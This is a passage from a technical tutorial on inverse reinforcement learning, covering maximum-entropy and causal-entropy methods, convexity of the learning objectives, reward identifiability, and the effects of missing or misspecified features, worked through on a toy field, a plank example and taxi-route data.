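| (0, 0) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | (2.4, −1.6) |
| (0.24, −0.16) | 67.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% | (0.62, −0.42) |
| (0.40, −0.27), the limit | 82.6% | 14.7% | 2.6% | (0, 0) |

Weights of (−1, −2.36) fit the data equally well, because the route probabilities depend only on 3w₁ − 2w₂.

### Adding up paths without listing them

Computing the slope requires the learner's expected totals, which are sums over all paths. A robot crossing a grid with 20 moves east and 20 moves north can take about 138 billion paths, but the grid has only 441 cells. Ziebart and colleagues therefore compute the totals cell by cell, in two passes.

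The *backward pass* works out Z(s), the sum of exp(total reward) over all paths from s to the goal:

1. Set Z to 1 at the goal.
2. For each state s and each action a that leads to s′, compute Z(s, a) = exp(r(s))·Z(s′).
3. Add these up over the actions to get Z(s), and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values cover the longest path allowed.

The probability of taking action a in state s is then Z(s, a)/Z(s). The *forward pass* places a probability of 1 on the starting cell and spreads it across the field according to these action probabilities. The total probability that arrives at a cell is its visitation frequency. Multiplying each cell's features by its visitation frequency and summing over all cells gives the learner's feature totals.

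With w = (−1, −2), the backward pass on the field gives weights at the start of e⁻⁶ = 0.00248 for route A, e⁻⁷ = 0.00091 for route B and e⁻⁸ = 0.00034 for route C, or 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% of their sum. The forward pass divides the probability among the three routes in these shares, which gives expected totals of 4.7 road cells and 0.85 grass cells.

Paths that loop can make this calculation fail. On a large open field with four possible moves from every cell, each extra step multiplies the number of paths by almost four. If the penalty per step is less than ln 4 ≈ 1.4, the number of paths grows faster than their exponentiated rewards shrink, and Z is infinite. Ziebart and colleagues note that this can happen even when every reward is negative. In their taxi study, they summed over only a fixed class of reasonably good paths, which was faster and excluded most loops.

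### Routes the expert never takes

The 80/20 expert never takes route C, but the fitted model takes it 2.6% of the time. If the learner has watched 200 trips without seeing C, it has good evidence against its model, which gives that record a probability of only 0.5%. But the method uses only the feature totals, which don't show which routes produced them, so more data wouldn't fix the error. The fit is worse for the expert who always takes B, because the model takes B only one day in three.

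Including the shade feature mostly solves this. With a weight of 5 on shade and 0 on road and grass, the model gives path B a probability of 98.7%. No finite weight raises this to 100%, because the formula gives every path a nonzero probability.

If the learner knows only the totals, there is a good argument for the maximum-entropy choice. Suppose the learner predicts the expert's route and receives a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the route the expert takes. If it predicts 80/20/0 and is right, its average penalty is 0.500, but the penalty is infinite if the expert ever takes C. The maximum-entropy prediction has an average penalty of 0.536 whichever row of the first table describes the expert. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) proves that, in general, no other prediction has a smaller worst-case average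 penalty.

The learner usually has the recorded trips as well as the totals. The argument shows that maximum entropy makes the best use of the totals, but not that a learner should ignore the other information in the trips.

Giving every path some probability helps when experts are careless. A trip with a pointless detour is unlikely under the model but possible, and if the model's paths include detours, it can match the feature totals of an expert who makes them. Maximum-margin planning has to use slack to account for such a trip, which can distort the weights.

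### Choosing actions instead of paths

Two methods from 2007 also model an expert who makes mistakes, but they assign probabilities to actions. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, describe both. In each state, the expert chooses action a with probability

P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q*(s, a))

where Q*(s, a) is the total reward of the best path that begins with a. Neu and Szepesvári choose the reward whose action probabilities are closest to the expert's, measured by squared difference. Ramachandran and Amir use the formula in *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, which computes a probability for every candidate reward.

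The Bayesian method can assign probabilities to several rewards instead of choosing one. Suppose the learner starts out thinking that two candidates for the field, w = (−1, −2) and w = (−1, −100), are equally likely. An expert with weights (−1, −2) takes A 66.5% of the time, and one with weights (−1, −100) almost always takes it. After the learner sees one trip on A, the probability of (−1, −2) falls to 40%, and after ten trips on A it is 1.7%. Gleave and Toyer like this feature, but say that the method is hard to scale and had only worked in relatively simple environments.

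On the field, the action formula and the path formula give the same result because the robot makes only one choice. They give different results when paths branch more than once. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good paths from place A to place B. Paths 1 and 2 start along the same road and separate later, while path 3 is separate from the start.

At A, the driver chooses between the shared road and path 3. Both lead to equally good paths, so the action formula gives each 50%. The shared road then splits into paths 1 and 2, which get 25% each. The path formula instead gives each of the three paths one third. The action formula also gives different shares for the trip back from B to A, because the roads fork in a different order.

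This effect is called *label bias*, a term from work on labelling sequences such as text. It can make the worst path the most likely. If path 3 has a reward of −1.2 and the others −1, the action formula gives path 3 45% and the others 27.5% each, while the path formula gives path 3 29% and the others 35.5% each. The action formula is also harder to fit because its likelihood isn't convex. However, Ratliff, Ziebart and colleagues (2009) prove in *Inverse Optimal Heuristic Control for Imitation Learning* that it stays within a fixed distance of a convex function.

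However, if paths 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small park they pass, a driver may well think of them as one route rather than separate options, and then 50/25/25 is more sensible. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the related criticism that the ratio of two paths' probabilities depends only on their rewards, so the model may miss the structure of the network and assign unreasonable probabilities.

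### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested both formulas on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. The records covered more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving over 12 weeks. The researchers matched them to a map of over 300,000 road segments and split them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded about 30% of the trips because they were too short, were too noisy or went in circles. They trained on 20% of the remaining trips and tested on the other 80%, or 7,403 trips.

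The reward was linear in 22 feature counts. They were the miles driven on each type of road, at each speed and with each number of lanes, plus the number of times the driver went straight on or turned left, right, hard left or hard right. The weights were the same for all trips, whatever the destination.

The models predicted the route of each test trip from its origin and destination. The table gives the average share of the distance that the predicted and actual routes had in common, the percentage of trips on which they shared at least 90% of the distance, and, for models that provide one, the average log-probability of the actual route.

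| Model | Distance shared | Trips with 90% shared | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action formula, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action formula, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The "lowest-cost" row gives the results of running an ordinary planner on the weights learned with the action formula. The planner's route does slightly better than the action formula's own most likely route, as we would expect from label bias.

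Maximum entropy did best on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report that the differences were statistically significant. But its lead over the action formula is modest, with about 165 more trips out of 7,403 in which the predicted and actual routes shared at least 90% of their distance. The gap in log-probability is more impressive, because if the logarithms are natural, maximum entropy made the typical actual route almost three times as likely as the action formula did. Part of this gap may arise because maximum entropy leaves poor paths out of its sum, and a model with fewer paths can give each one more probability.

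Better features helped more than switching from the action formula to maximum entropy did. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* added the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion, and the shared distance rose to 82.6%, with at least 90% of the distance shared on 61.0% of trips. Its fastest-route baseline was 72.5%, nearly the same as before, so the two sets of results are probably comparable.

Because the model gives probabilities for paths instead of predicting a single one, it can also estimate where a driver is going partway through a trip. Bayes' rule turns the probability of the path so far into a probability for each possible destination. The group used this to guess which of five places a taxi was heading for.

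### When actions can fail

A road network is deterministic, since a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. The derivation needs more care when an action can have several outcomes.

Suppose a plank lies across a ditch on the field and leads straight to the goal. Half the time it holds and the robot's total reward is 0; otherwise it breaks and the total is −100. The only other choice is route A, with a total of −6. The plank's average total is −50, so a sensible expert takes A.

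In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues handled randomness by treating the outcome of every action as fixed before the robot sets off. The field is then deterministic, so the path formula applies, and the learner can average the results over all possible outcomes. But this describes a robot that knows the outcomes in advance. The robot takes the plank 99.8% of the time if the plank is going to hold and almost never if it is going to break, so on average it takes the plank about 50% of the time.

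Even this average is usually too expensive to compute. They therefore assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that Z is the same for every set of outcomes, which gives

P(p) ≈ exp(w·μ(p)) / Z(w) × (the transition probabilities along p, multiplied together)

The lucky crossing now has a weight of ½·e⁰ = 0.5 and route A has a weight of e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.0025, so the model takes the plank 99.5% of the time. No penalty for falling in the ditch can change this, because the unlucky crossing already has almost no weight. If the expert takes A every day, the learner has to fit that behavior by changing other reward weights, for instance by making road cells rewarding.

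Gleave and Toyer explain that in this model, the agent can control chance outcomes by giving up reward. Here it can make the plank hold by giving up −ln ½, or about 0.69, units of reward. In reality, no policy can make the plank hold on more than half of its crossings.

The 2008 algorithm doesn't quite follow the formula either. The formula implies that nearly every crossing succeeds, while the forward pass uses the real transition probabilities, under which half of them fail. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) found that the published algorithms compute the visitation frequencies only approximately, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. Their exact algorithm learned better rewards in their experiments. They also showed that the formula exactly solves a different problem, finding the path distribution closest to the environment's own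 dynamics that still matches the expert's totals. This gives the formula a proper derivation, but the formula still overstates how often the robot's crossings succeed.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey solved the problem in 2010 by changing the kind of entropy. The entropy of a path distribution includes the environment's randomness as well as the agent's. Crossing the plank adds the entropy of a coin toss, ln 2, so maximizing entropy favours the plank for its risk. Osa and colleagues call this "bonus entropy". *Causal entropy* leaves it out by adding up only the uncertainty in the agent's own choices, given the state it is in when it makes each one:

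H_causal = E[ −Σ ln π(a_t | s_t) ]

Maximizing causal entropy while matching the expert's totals gives a policy that the learner can compute backwards from the goal:

Q(s, a) = r(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The sum in the first line runs over next states, and the one in the second line runs over actions. This is ordinary value iteration with the maximum over actions replaced by a "soft" maximum, so better actions are more likely but none is certain. In the same notation, the 2008 approximation has

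Q(s, a) = r(s) + ln Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′))

The non-causal version of maximum-entropy IRL averages the exponentials of the values instead of the values themselves, so one very good outcome can outweigh a terrible one. The causal version gives the plank its true average value of −50, compared with −6 for route A, so the probability of taking the plank is about e⁻⁴⁴, or effectively zero.

The gradient for learning the weights is still the expert's feature totals minus the learner's, and the forward pass with real transition probabilities is now exact. Gleave and Toyer prove that when every action has a fixed outcome, the causal version gives the same path probabilities as the 2008 formula, so the results on the field and in the taxi study don't change.

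Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal version on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances. They generated five flights of 100 time steps by adding noise to a controller designed for hovering, and learned a quadratic cost from them. Maximum-margin planning did badly because no quadratic cost makes these noisy flights optimal. The best controller under the causal-entropy cost always did at least as well as the demonstrations on the original cost, and often did better. The original cost was also quadratic, so the learner had the right features.

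## Which of these learning problems are convex, and what does that guarantee?

The maximum-entropy learner can climb to the best weights without getting stuck, and the maximum-margin learner can follow a slope downhill. Both rely on convexity. A function f is convex if, between any two points u and v, it never rises above the straight line joining its values there:

f(t·u + (1−t)·v) ≤ t·f(u) + (1−t)·f(v)  for every t between 0 and 1

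Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. The function never rises above the straight line joining two points on its graph. So if a lower point exists anywhere, the function is below its starting value everywhere between the two points, however close to the start.

### One proof for four methods

The best achievable value V*(w), the maximum of w·μ(π) over all policies π, is convex in the weights w. If π is the best policy for weights partway between u and v, its value there is the corresponding weighted average of its values under u and v, because w·μ(π) is linear in w for any fixed policy. Those two values are at most V*(u) and V*(v), so V* at the intermediate weights lies on or below the straight line between V*(u) and V*(v).

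On the field, V* is −6 at weights (−1, −2), where route A is best, and −4 at (−1, −1), where route C is best. At the midpoint, (−1, −1.5), every route scores −6, which is below −5, the average of the two endpoint values. The average is higher because it uses the best route for each endpoint, while the midpoint value comes from a single policy.

The methods of the previous sections all minimize a version of the same function:

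F(w) = max over π of [ w·μ(π) + b(π) ] − w·μ_E

Here b(π) depends on the policy but not on the weights, so the proof still works. Subtracting w·μ_E doesn't affect convexity, because that term is linear in w.

| Method | b(π) | Limits or penalties on w |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | 0 | length at most 1 |
| Syed and Schapire | 0 | non-negative, adding up to 1 |
| Maximum-margin planning | loss of the path | penalty on squared length |
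| Maximum causal entropy | causal entropy of the policy | none |

All these limits and penalties are convex too, and so is an average over several maps. For Abbeel and Ng, the minimum of F is the negative of the distance from the expert's point to the nearest mixture of policies. For Syed and Schapire, the minimum is the guaranteed gain v*.

Let d = 3w₁ − 2w₂, the amount by which A beats B on the field and also the amount by which B beats C. If the expert takes B, the maximum-margin shortfall is the larger of 6 + d and 4 − d. Plotted against d, this is a V with its lowest point at d = −1, where it equals the slack of 5 found earlier. The function has no derivative at that point, which is why Ratliff and colleagues needed the subgradient method.

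Convexity and the penalty on the weights together guarantee a rate of convergence. With a fixed step size α (at most 1/λ), the squared distance to the best weights shrinks by a factor of 1 − αλ per step until the weights are within about C·√(α/λ) of the best ones, where C bounds the magnitude of the slope. Steps that shrink like 1/t reach the minimum itself, but more slowly. The objective can increase on individual steps because the method fixes the step sizes in advance.

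Comparing the planned path with the best path in a corridor, a remedy for careless demonstrations, makes the objective nonconvex for the same reason. It replaces the linear term w·μ_E with a maximum over the corridor, so the objective becomes one convex function minus another, which can have any number of local minima.

### The curvature of the maximum-entropy objective

When every action has a fixed outcome, the maximum-entropy objective is ln Z(w) − w·μ_E, where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·μ(p)) over all paths. Differentiating ln Z once gives the learner's expected feature totals. Differentiating again gives their covariance matrix:

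∂² ln Z / ∂w_i ∂w_j = E[μ_i μ_j] − E[μ_i] E[μ_j]

The curvature in a direction v is therefore the variance of v·μ(p) over the model's paths. Variances are never negative, so the function is convex.

At zero weights the three routes are equally likely. Their road totals of 6, 3 and 0 have a variance of 6, their grass totals of 0, 2 and 4 have a variance of 8/3, and the covariance is −4. The objective's curvature is about 113 in the direction (3, −2). It is exactly 0 in the direction (2, 3), because every route scores 12 under those weights, so moving the weights in that direction leaves the fit unchanged.

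### Apprenticeship learning as one linear program

The problem can also be solved by optimizing over the policy, but it isn't convex in the action probabilities, as Gleave and Toyer point out for the maximum-entropy version. The chance of reaching a cell is a product of the probabilities of the actions that lead there, and products of unknowns are generally not convex.

Syed and colleagues avoided the products by making the visitation frequencies x(s, a) the unknowns. Any non-negative numbers are the visitation frequencies of some policy if they satisfy one linear equation per state:

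Σ x(s, a) = (chance of starting in s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

The left side adds up the actions taken in s, and the right side counts the arrivals in s. The linear program then maximizes a number B, subject to these equations and to one inequality per feature:

B ≤ Σ x(s, a) φ_i(s) − (expert's total for feature i)

At the solution, B equals the guaranteed gain v*, and the policy takes each action with probability proportional to its x. Planning and learning happen in a single program with no outer loop.

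For the expert who steps back once on route B (4 road cells and 3 grass cells), the program maximizes the variable B subject to B ≤ 4 − 6a − 3b and B ≤ 3 − 2b − 4c, where a, b and c are the probabilities that the robot takes each route. The maximum is 1, the v* found earlier, and every mixture with a = c reaches it.

The program has one unknown per state-action pair, or about 65,000 for a 128 by 128 grid with four moves. On that grid, it took 80 seconds to find a policy worth 95% of the expert's value, while the fastest version of the game-theoretic algorithm took 308. The gap was much wider with many features. On a 48 by 48 grid with one feature per cell, the program took 11 seconds and the other algorithm about 1,400.

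*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) generalizes this change of variables. Any convex penalty on a policy's action probabilities, such as negative entropy, stays convex in the visitation frequencies. The paper also allows limits on safety costs, which are linear in those frequencies.

### Hand-picked features are not needed

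The proof that V* is convex does not depend on the features. A policy's value is the sum over states of its visitation frequency times the reward, so it is linear in the rewards. Every learning problem in the table of methods is therefore convex in the reward itself. If the reward is linear in some parameters, a straight line in parameter space maps to a straight line in reward space, so the problem is also convex in those parameters.

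Hand-picked features are one way to meet this condition. One free number per state also meets it. So does a fixed kernel, in which

r(s) = α₁K(s, s₁) + … + α_nK(s, s_n)

where K is a fixed measure of similarity between states, s₁ to s_n are reference states, and the learner estimates only the α's. If the learner also tunes how quickly the similarity K falls off with distance, each α multiplies another unknown and the guarantee is gone.

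*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) uses Ng and Russell's program with one reward per state and no features. It rewrites the program so that CVXPY, a standard Python package for convex problems, can solve it directly. On a 16 by 16 grid, solving it took 1.65 seconds, and the best policy under the recovered reward matched the true one in 94% of the states. The paper also gives the value of the L1 penalty λ above which the program returns the all-zero reward. On the field that threshold is 1, which explains why the earlier program returned zeros at λ = 1.5 but not at 0.75.

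They also claim that most formulations of inverse reinforcement learning are nonconvex, so solvers can only search for a local optimum. This is true for neural-network rewards, but the four methods above are convex when the reward is linear.

Features can still make such programs smaller. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, presents a quadratic program whose unknowns are the feature weights, the values of the expert's policy and a slack for every action the expert rejected. The program needs no planner because the expert's policy is given in full, so linear constraints can define its values. For systems with linear dynamics, *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) finds the matrix of a quadratic cost with another kind of convex program, which constrains certain matrices to be positive.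 If the estimates of the expert's controller are exact, the recovered cost is equivalent to the expert's.

### What a product of two weights does

Suppose road has a weight of 0 and the learner estimates only the grass weight w. For the expert who takes A 80% of the time and B 20%, the maximum-entropy objective is

f(w) = ln(1 + e^(2w) + e^(4w)) − 0.4w

This is convex. Now write w = u·v, as a network with two layers of one unit each would, and let the learner adjust u and v:

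f is 0.54 at (u, v) = (1, −1) and at (−1, 1), but 1.10 at their midpoint (0, 0)

f is not convex in (u, v). Near zero it is approximately 1.10 + 1.6uv, which is below 1.10 when u and v have opposite signs and above 1.10 when they have the same sign. The origin is therefore a saddle point, and a learner that starts exactly there never moves because the slope is zero.

A saddle is a fairly mild problem, since a small random push gets the learner off it, and this example has no false minimum. Adding a bend to the reward function makes learning harder. If the grass reward is −max(0, u) and the learner starts at u = −1, the reward is 0 and small changes to u don't affect it, so the learner stays at a loss of 1.10, although u = 1 would give 0.54.

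Larger networks combine many such products and bends. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that an algorithm can still find the globally best reward when the network has two layers, fixed random signs in the output layer, and a very large number of hidden units. With so many units, each one's weights need to change very little. The network is almost linear in its trained weights near the starting point, so the problem is close to convex there. The bound on the number of steps grows like 1/ε⁸ in the accuracy ε, or 100 million steps before constants for ε = 0.1.

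The maximum-entropy method also loses its original justification when the reward is a neural network. Gleave and Toyer show that learners can still maximize the likelihood of the demonstrations with a nonlinear reward, but that this is no longer equivalent to maximizing entropy while matching the demonstrations' feature totals. They add that the approach seems to work well in practice.

### Linear rewards with nonconvex objectives

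Some objectives are not convex even when the reward is linear. Under the action formula from 2007, the negative log-probability of the expert's action includes −Q*(s, a), where Q*(s, a) is the total reward of the best path from s that begins with a. Q* is a maximum of linear functions of the reward weights, so it is convex, and subtracting it can make the objective non-convex.

To see the effect, change the field so that A and C both start through a gate and B doesn't. The expert always uses the gate, and then takes A on six days out of ten and C on four. The average loss under the action formula is

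ln(1 + e^(−|d|)) + ln(e^d + e^(−d)) − 0.2d

where the first term is for the gate and the rest for the choice behind it. This has its lowest point at d ≈ 0.62, with a loss of 1.18. It also has a false minimum at d ≈ −0.24, with a loss of 1.35, and a small hump between them that reaches 1.39 at d = 0. A learner that starts with weights favouring C stops at the false minimum, still believing that C is better than A. The path formula gives ln(e^d + 1 + e^(−d)) − 0.2d, which has a single valley with its bottom at about d = 0.3.

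The causal-entropy policy from 2010 replaces the best path with a soft maximum. Its negative log-probability for an action is V(s) − r(s) minus the average of V over the possible next states. If every action has a fixed outcome, the V terms along a trip cancel except for the one at the start, which leaves the convex objective from the table. With random outcomes, the V terms don't fully cancel. On a trip where the plank held, the sum also contains ½V(held) − ½V(broke), and subtracting the convex function V(broke) can make the objective nonconvex.

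Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this makes the likelihood nonconvex in general when the dynamics are random. With unlimited data, the leftovers average to zero, and the likelihood and F have the same minimum. With a finite number of trips they differ, and it is better to minimize F because it is always convex.

The 2008 treatment of random dynamics involves more than one objective, and the exact one may not be convex. It defines a path's probability as an average over sets of outcomes o, each with its own normalizer Z(w, o). The negative logarithm of this average acts like a soft minimum of the functions ln Z(w, o). Each of these functions is convex, but a minimum of convex functions can have several local minima.

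The approximation that assumes the same Z for all outcomes is convex. Z is then a sum of exp(w·μ(p)) terms, each multiplied by a fixed transition probability, so the covariance proof still applies. Ziebart and colleagues claimed convexity only for deterministic problems. They called the likelihood convex, but they were maximizing it, so they meant concave. Their published algorithm gains little from the approximation's convexity because, as Snoswell and colleagues found, it computes inexact visitation frequencies. Its gradients are therefore inexact too, and it can stop at weights that don't maximize the stated likelihood.

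### What the minimum leaves open

F has only k inputs, but evaluating F or its slope requires solving a planning problem each time. With λ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, the subgradient method's squared distance to the minimizer shrinks by 1% per step, so a thousandfold reduction takes about 690 steps. With 100 training maps, that requires 69,000 planner runs.

A convex function may have no minimum. If the expert always takes A, the maximum-entropy objective is ln(1 + e^(−d) + e^(−2d)), which falls towards 0 as d grows but never reaches it, so the weights grow without bound unless a penalty or a limit stops them.

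When a minimum exists, there may be many. For example, the weights (0.40, −0.27) and (−1, −2.36) fit the 80/20 expert equally well. On the second field, the first pair gives the 10 road cells a score of 4.0 and the 4 grass cells −1.1, so the robot stays on the road. The second pair gives them −10 and −9.4, so the robot prefers the grass. The reward is not unique whenever the paths' feature totals lie on a line, as they do here, although Snoswell and colleagues say that the method leads to a unique reward.

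A penalty on squared length makes the minimum unique because it adds curvature in every direction. It selects the shortest weights in the valley, here (0.40, −0.27), even though there is no evidence that the expert's weights are short. Following the gradient from zero without a penalty leads to the same weights, because the gradient never has a component along (2, 3).

The linear program of Syed and colleagues can also have many optimal policies. They tested it in a driving simulator on three experts, each best at one feature and mediocre at the others. The guaranteed gain was 0, as it was for the top-speed driver in the 2007 study, so any policy that did at least as well as the expert on every feature was optimal. With the fast-driving expert, the program's policy had an average value of 8.84 over randomly drawn weights, against 8.25 for the expert and 9.83 for the game-theoretic algorithm.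 Both algorithms have the same guarantee, and Syed and colleagues suggest that the program fails to break ties well.

Even a unique minimum need not be the true reward. If no reward in the allowed set makes the expert optimal, minimizing F returns one under which the expert is least suboptimal, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2023. The minimum can also be the zero reward, which is uninformative because it makes every policy optimal. For example, if an expert always takes B, only multiples of (2, 3) fit. If the same expert, on another field, picks a route with 2 road cells and 1 grass cell over a route with 4 road cells and a route with 2 grass cells, only multiples of (1, 2) fit that choice. Zero is the only reward that fits both fields. Lazzati and colleagues show that, in linear MDPs, zero is the only reward that fits when no flat boundary separates the features of the expert's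 actions from those of the rejected ones.

### When the features determine the weights

Even in principle, behaviour can reveal only part of a reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts the dimensions along which a reward can change without changing any policy's value. If the reward may depend on the state, the action and the next state, a problem with 100 states and 4 actions has 40,000 unknown reward values and at least 39,699 such dimensions. They come from potential shaping and from moving reward between possible next states while keeping the expected reward the same.

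For rewards that depend only on the state and action, the causal-entropy equations show what remains open. Since ln π = Q − V and Q is the reward plus the discounted average of the next V, we can solve for the reward:

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

For an entropy-regularized expert, every function V of the state gives a reward that produces the same policy π. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that this is the only ambiguity, so the policy determines the reward up to one free number per state.

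Restricting the reward to a few features can prevent different rewards from producing the same policy. Two weight vectors produce the same policy only if their rewards differ by a shaping term. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) therefore find that the weights are identifiable when the features are linearly independent and no nonzero combination of them is a shaping term.

The field fails this test. Let h(s) be the points collected on the way to cell s, at 2 per road cell and 3 per grass cell. Every route reaches the goal with 12 points, so h is well defined, and the reward with weights (2, 3) is exactly the shaping term built from h. Adding one grass cell to C breaks the coincidence. The routes then have totals of (6, 0), (3, 2) and (0, 5), and no nonzero weights make them all equal. If an expert with weights (−1, −2) chooses by the maximum-entropy formula, A is e¹ times as likely as B,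 and B is e³ times as likely as C. That gives two equations:

3w₁ − 2w₂ = 1  and  3w₁ − 3w₂ = 3

Subtracting the two equations gives w₂ = −2, and then w₁ = −1. With one weight per cell, they would have to determine 16 weights. Identifying the weights usually requires the designer to keep the number of features small, though the problem is convex either way.

Using few features does not guarantee a unique reward if those features can be combined into shaping terms. For a controller with one state variable and a general quadratic reward, Cao and colleagues find that three coefficients stay free, because a quadratic V produces a quadratic shaping term. If the reward cannot depend on the action, there is at most one solution.

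Using several experts can also help. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition under which linear rewards can be recovered exactly. For two experts, the matrix of equations from their policies, with the features added, must have rank 2|S| + k, which is the number of unknowns, counting one value per state for each expert and the k weights.

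Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show how quickly the weights converge. They measure error by the curvature of F, so an error along (2, 3) on the original field counts as zero. With linear rewards, the squared error shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. If the features can't express the expert's reward exactly, the same rate holds for the error relative to the best-fitting weights. Earlier guarantees for F itself shrank like 1/√n, so a tenfold improvement needed 100 times as many demonstrations instead of 10 times as many.

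All these identifiability results need an expert who randomises. If the expert on the lengthened field takes A every day, the learner has no ratios to solve, only the inequalities that A beats B and C. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2023 that the exact form of the randomness matters. Under bonuses that let the expert drop some actions completely, or under safety limits, the reward can no longer be determined even up to shaping.

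## What happens when the designer's features are incomplete or wrong?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that some weighted sum of the designer's features equals the expert's reward. Abbeel and Ng write only two sentences about the case where no weighted sum does. They say that the learner then does worse than the expert by an amount proportional to the largest error in approximating the reward. They omit the proof, which takes only a few lines.

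### How much the learner can lose

Write the true reward as w·φ(s) + e(s), where e(s) is the part that the features can't express, and let e_max be the largest size of e(s) in any state. The value of a policy then has two parts:

V(π) = w·μ(π) + E[ Σ γ^t e(s_t) ]

If the learner's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, the first parts differ by at most ε, as before. The second part lies between −e_max/(1−γ) and e_max/(1−γ), because 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). In the worst case, the errors favour the expert wherever it goes and count against the learner wherever it goes, so

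V(expert) − V(learner) ≤ ε + 2·e_max / (1−γ)

Abbeel and Ng write the loss as O(e_max), which leaves out a factor of 2/(1−γ), or 200 on their grid, where γ = 0.99. Halving e_max halves the bound, so it is fair to call the degradation "graceful", but small errors in each cell can add up to a large loss over many steps.

For example, suppose each cell of a field is grass or road, and wet or dry. The reward is −1 for each step on wet grass and 0 for any other step. The designer supplies three features: grass, wet, and a constant that equals 1 everywhere. The best weights are −0.5, −0.5 and 0.25.

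| Cell | True reward | Best linear fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Dry grass | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wet road | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wet grass | −1 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

No other weights have a smaller worst error, because any weighted sum of these features gives dry road plus wet grass the same total as dry grass plus wet road. The true totals are −1 and 0, so the four errors must add up to at least 1 in size, and at least one of them must be 0.25 or more. With γ = 0.9, values run from −10 to 0, and the bound allows a loss of 2 × 0.25 / 0.1 = 5, half the range.

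The projection method can lose that much. Suppose the robot patrols one patch of the field each day, and there is one patch of each kind. The expert chooses between dry grass and wet road by a fair coin toss, so it never incurs a penalty, and its feature expectations are (5, 5, 10). If the algorithm starts from the dry-road policy, its first weights reward grass and wetness equally, and the planner returns wet grass. A fair coin toss between dry road and wet grass has the same feature expectations as the expert, so the algorithm stops there, with a robot that spends half its days on wet grass and loses 5 on average. If the algorithm starts from dry grass instead, the planner returns wet road and the robot loses nothing.

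Adding a fourth feature, "wet and grass", removes the error. The expert's total for it is 0, so a policy that matches the expert's feature totals exactly stays off wet grass.

But the designer has to think of that feature. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim warn that the results of the early methods depend heavily on the choice of features. One of their test rewards is +1 near objects of two particular colours, −2 near the first colour but not the second, and 0 elsewhere. The raw features record only whether an object of each colour is within some distance. By the same argument as for wet grass, every weighted sum of these features is wrong by at least 0.75 somewhere. Choi and Kim's algorithm builds the missing conjunctions of features automatically.

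### A missing feature distorts the other weights

The bound applies only where the expert gave the demonstrations. A missing feature can do more harm elsewhere, because the learner attributes its effect to the features it has.

Suppose the expert dislikes road and grass equally, at −1 per cell, but one cell of route A is in the shade, which is worth an extra 3. Route A scores −3, C scores −4 and B scores −5, so the expert takes A. Without a shade feature, the learner can only fit this choice by giving grass a higher cost than road. Maximum-margin planning with a floor of 2 learns the same costs as before, 2 for road and 5.5 for grass. The second field has no shade and offers a choice of 10 road cells or 4 grass cells. The robot stays on the road and scores −10, while the expert would have crossed the grass for −4.

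Missing features also cost accuracy on real data: the Pittsburgh taxi predictions improved once the model included the time of day and road conditions.

### Features that always occur together

Suppose the designer describes cells by road, grass and the colour green, and all the grass on the first field is green. Each route then has the same score under the weights (−1, −2, 0) as under (−1, 0, −2), so no demonstration on that field can distinguish them. On another field, the robot has to choose between 8 road cells and 6 cells of brown grass. Under the first weights, the grass scores −12 and the road −8, so the robot takes the road. Under the second, the grass scores 0, so the robot crosses it.

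A penalty on squared length would split the weight equally, into (−1, −1, −1), so brown grass would score −6 and the robot would cross it. If the expert disliked grass because it is muddy, crossing it would be the wrong choice.

### Terrain the designer never considered

The designer had no feature for the pond on the second field. Adding a feature for water isn't enough, because the training field has no water from which to learn the feature's weight.

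*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem for rewards that a designer writes by hand. In its example, a designer named Alice expects her robot to meet only dirt, grass and targets, but the robot later comes across lava. The paper proposes that the robot treat Alice's weights as evidence about what she wants, and interpret them in light of the environment she had in mind.

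Let w̃ be the weights she writes, and let μ̃ be the feature expectations of a robot that follows them in the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour there, as judged by her true weights w:
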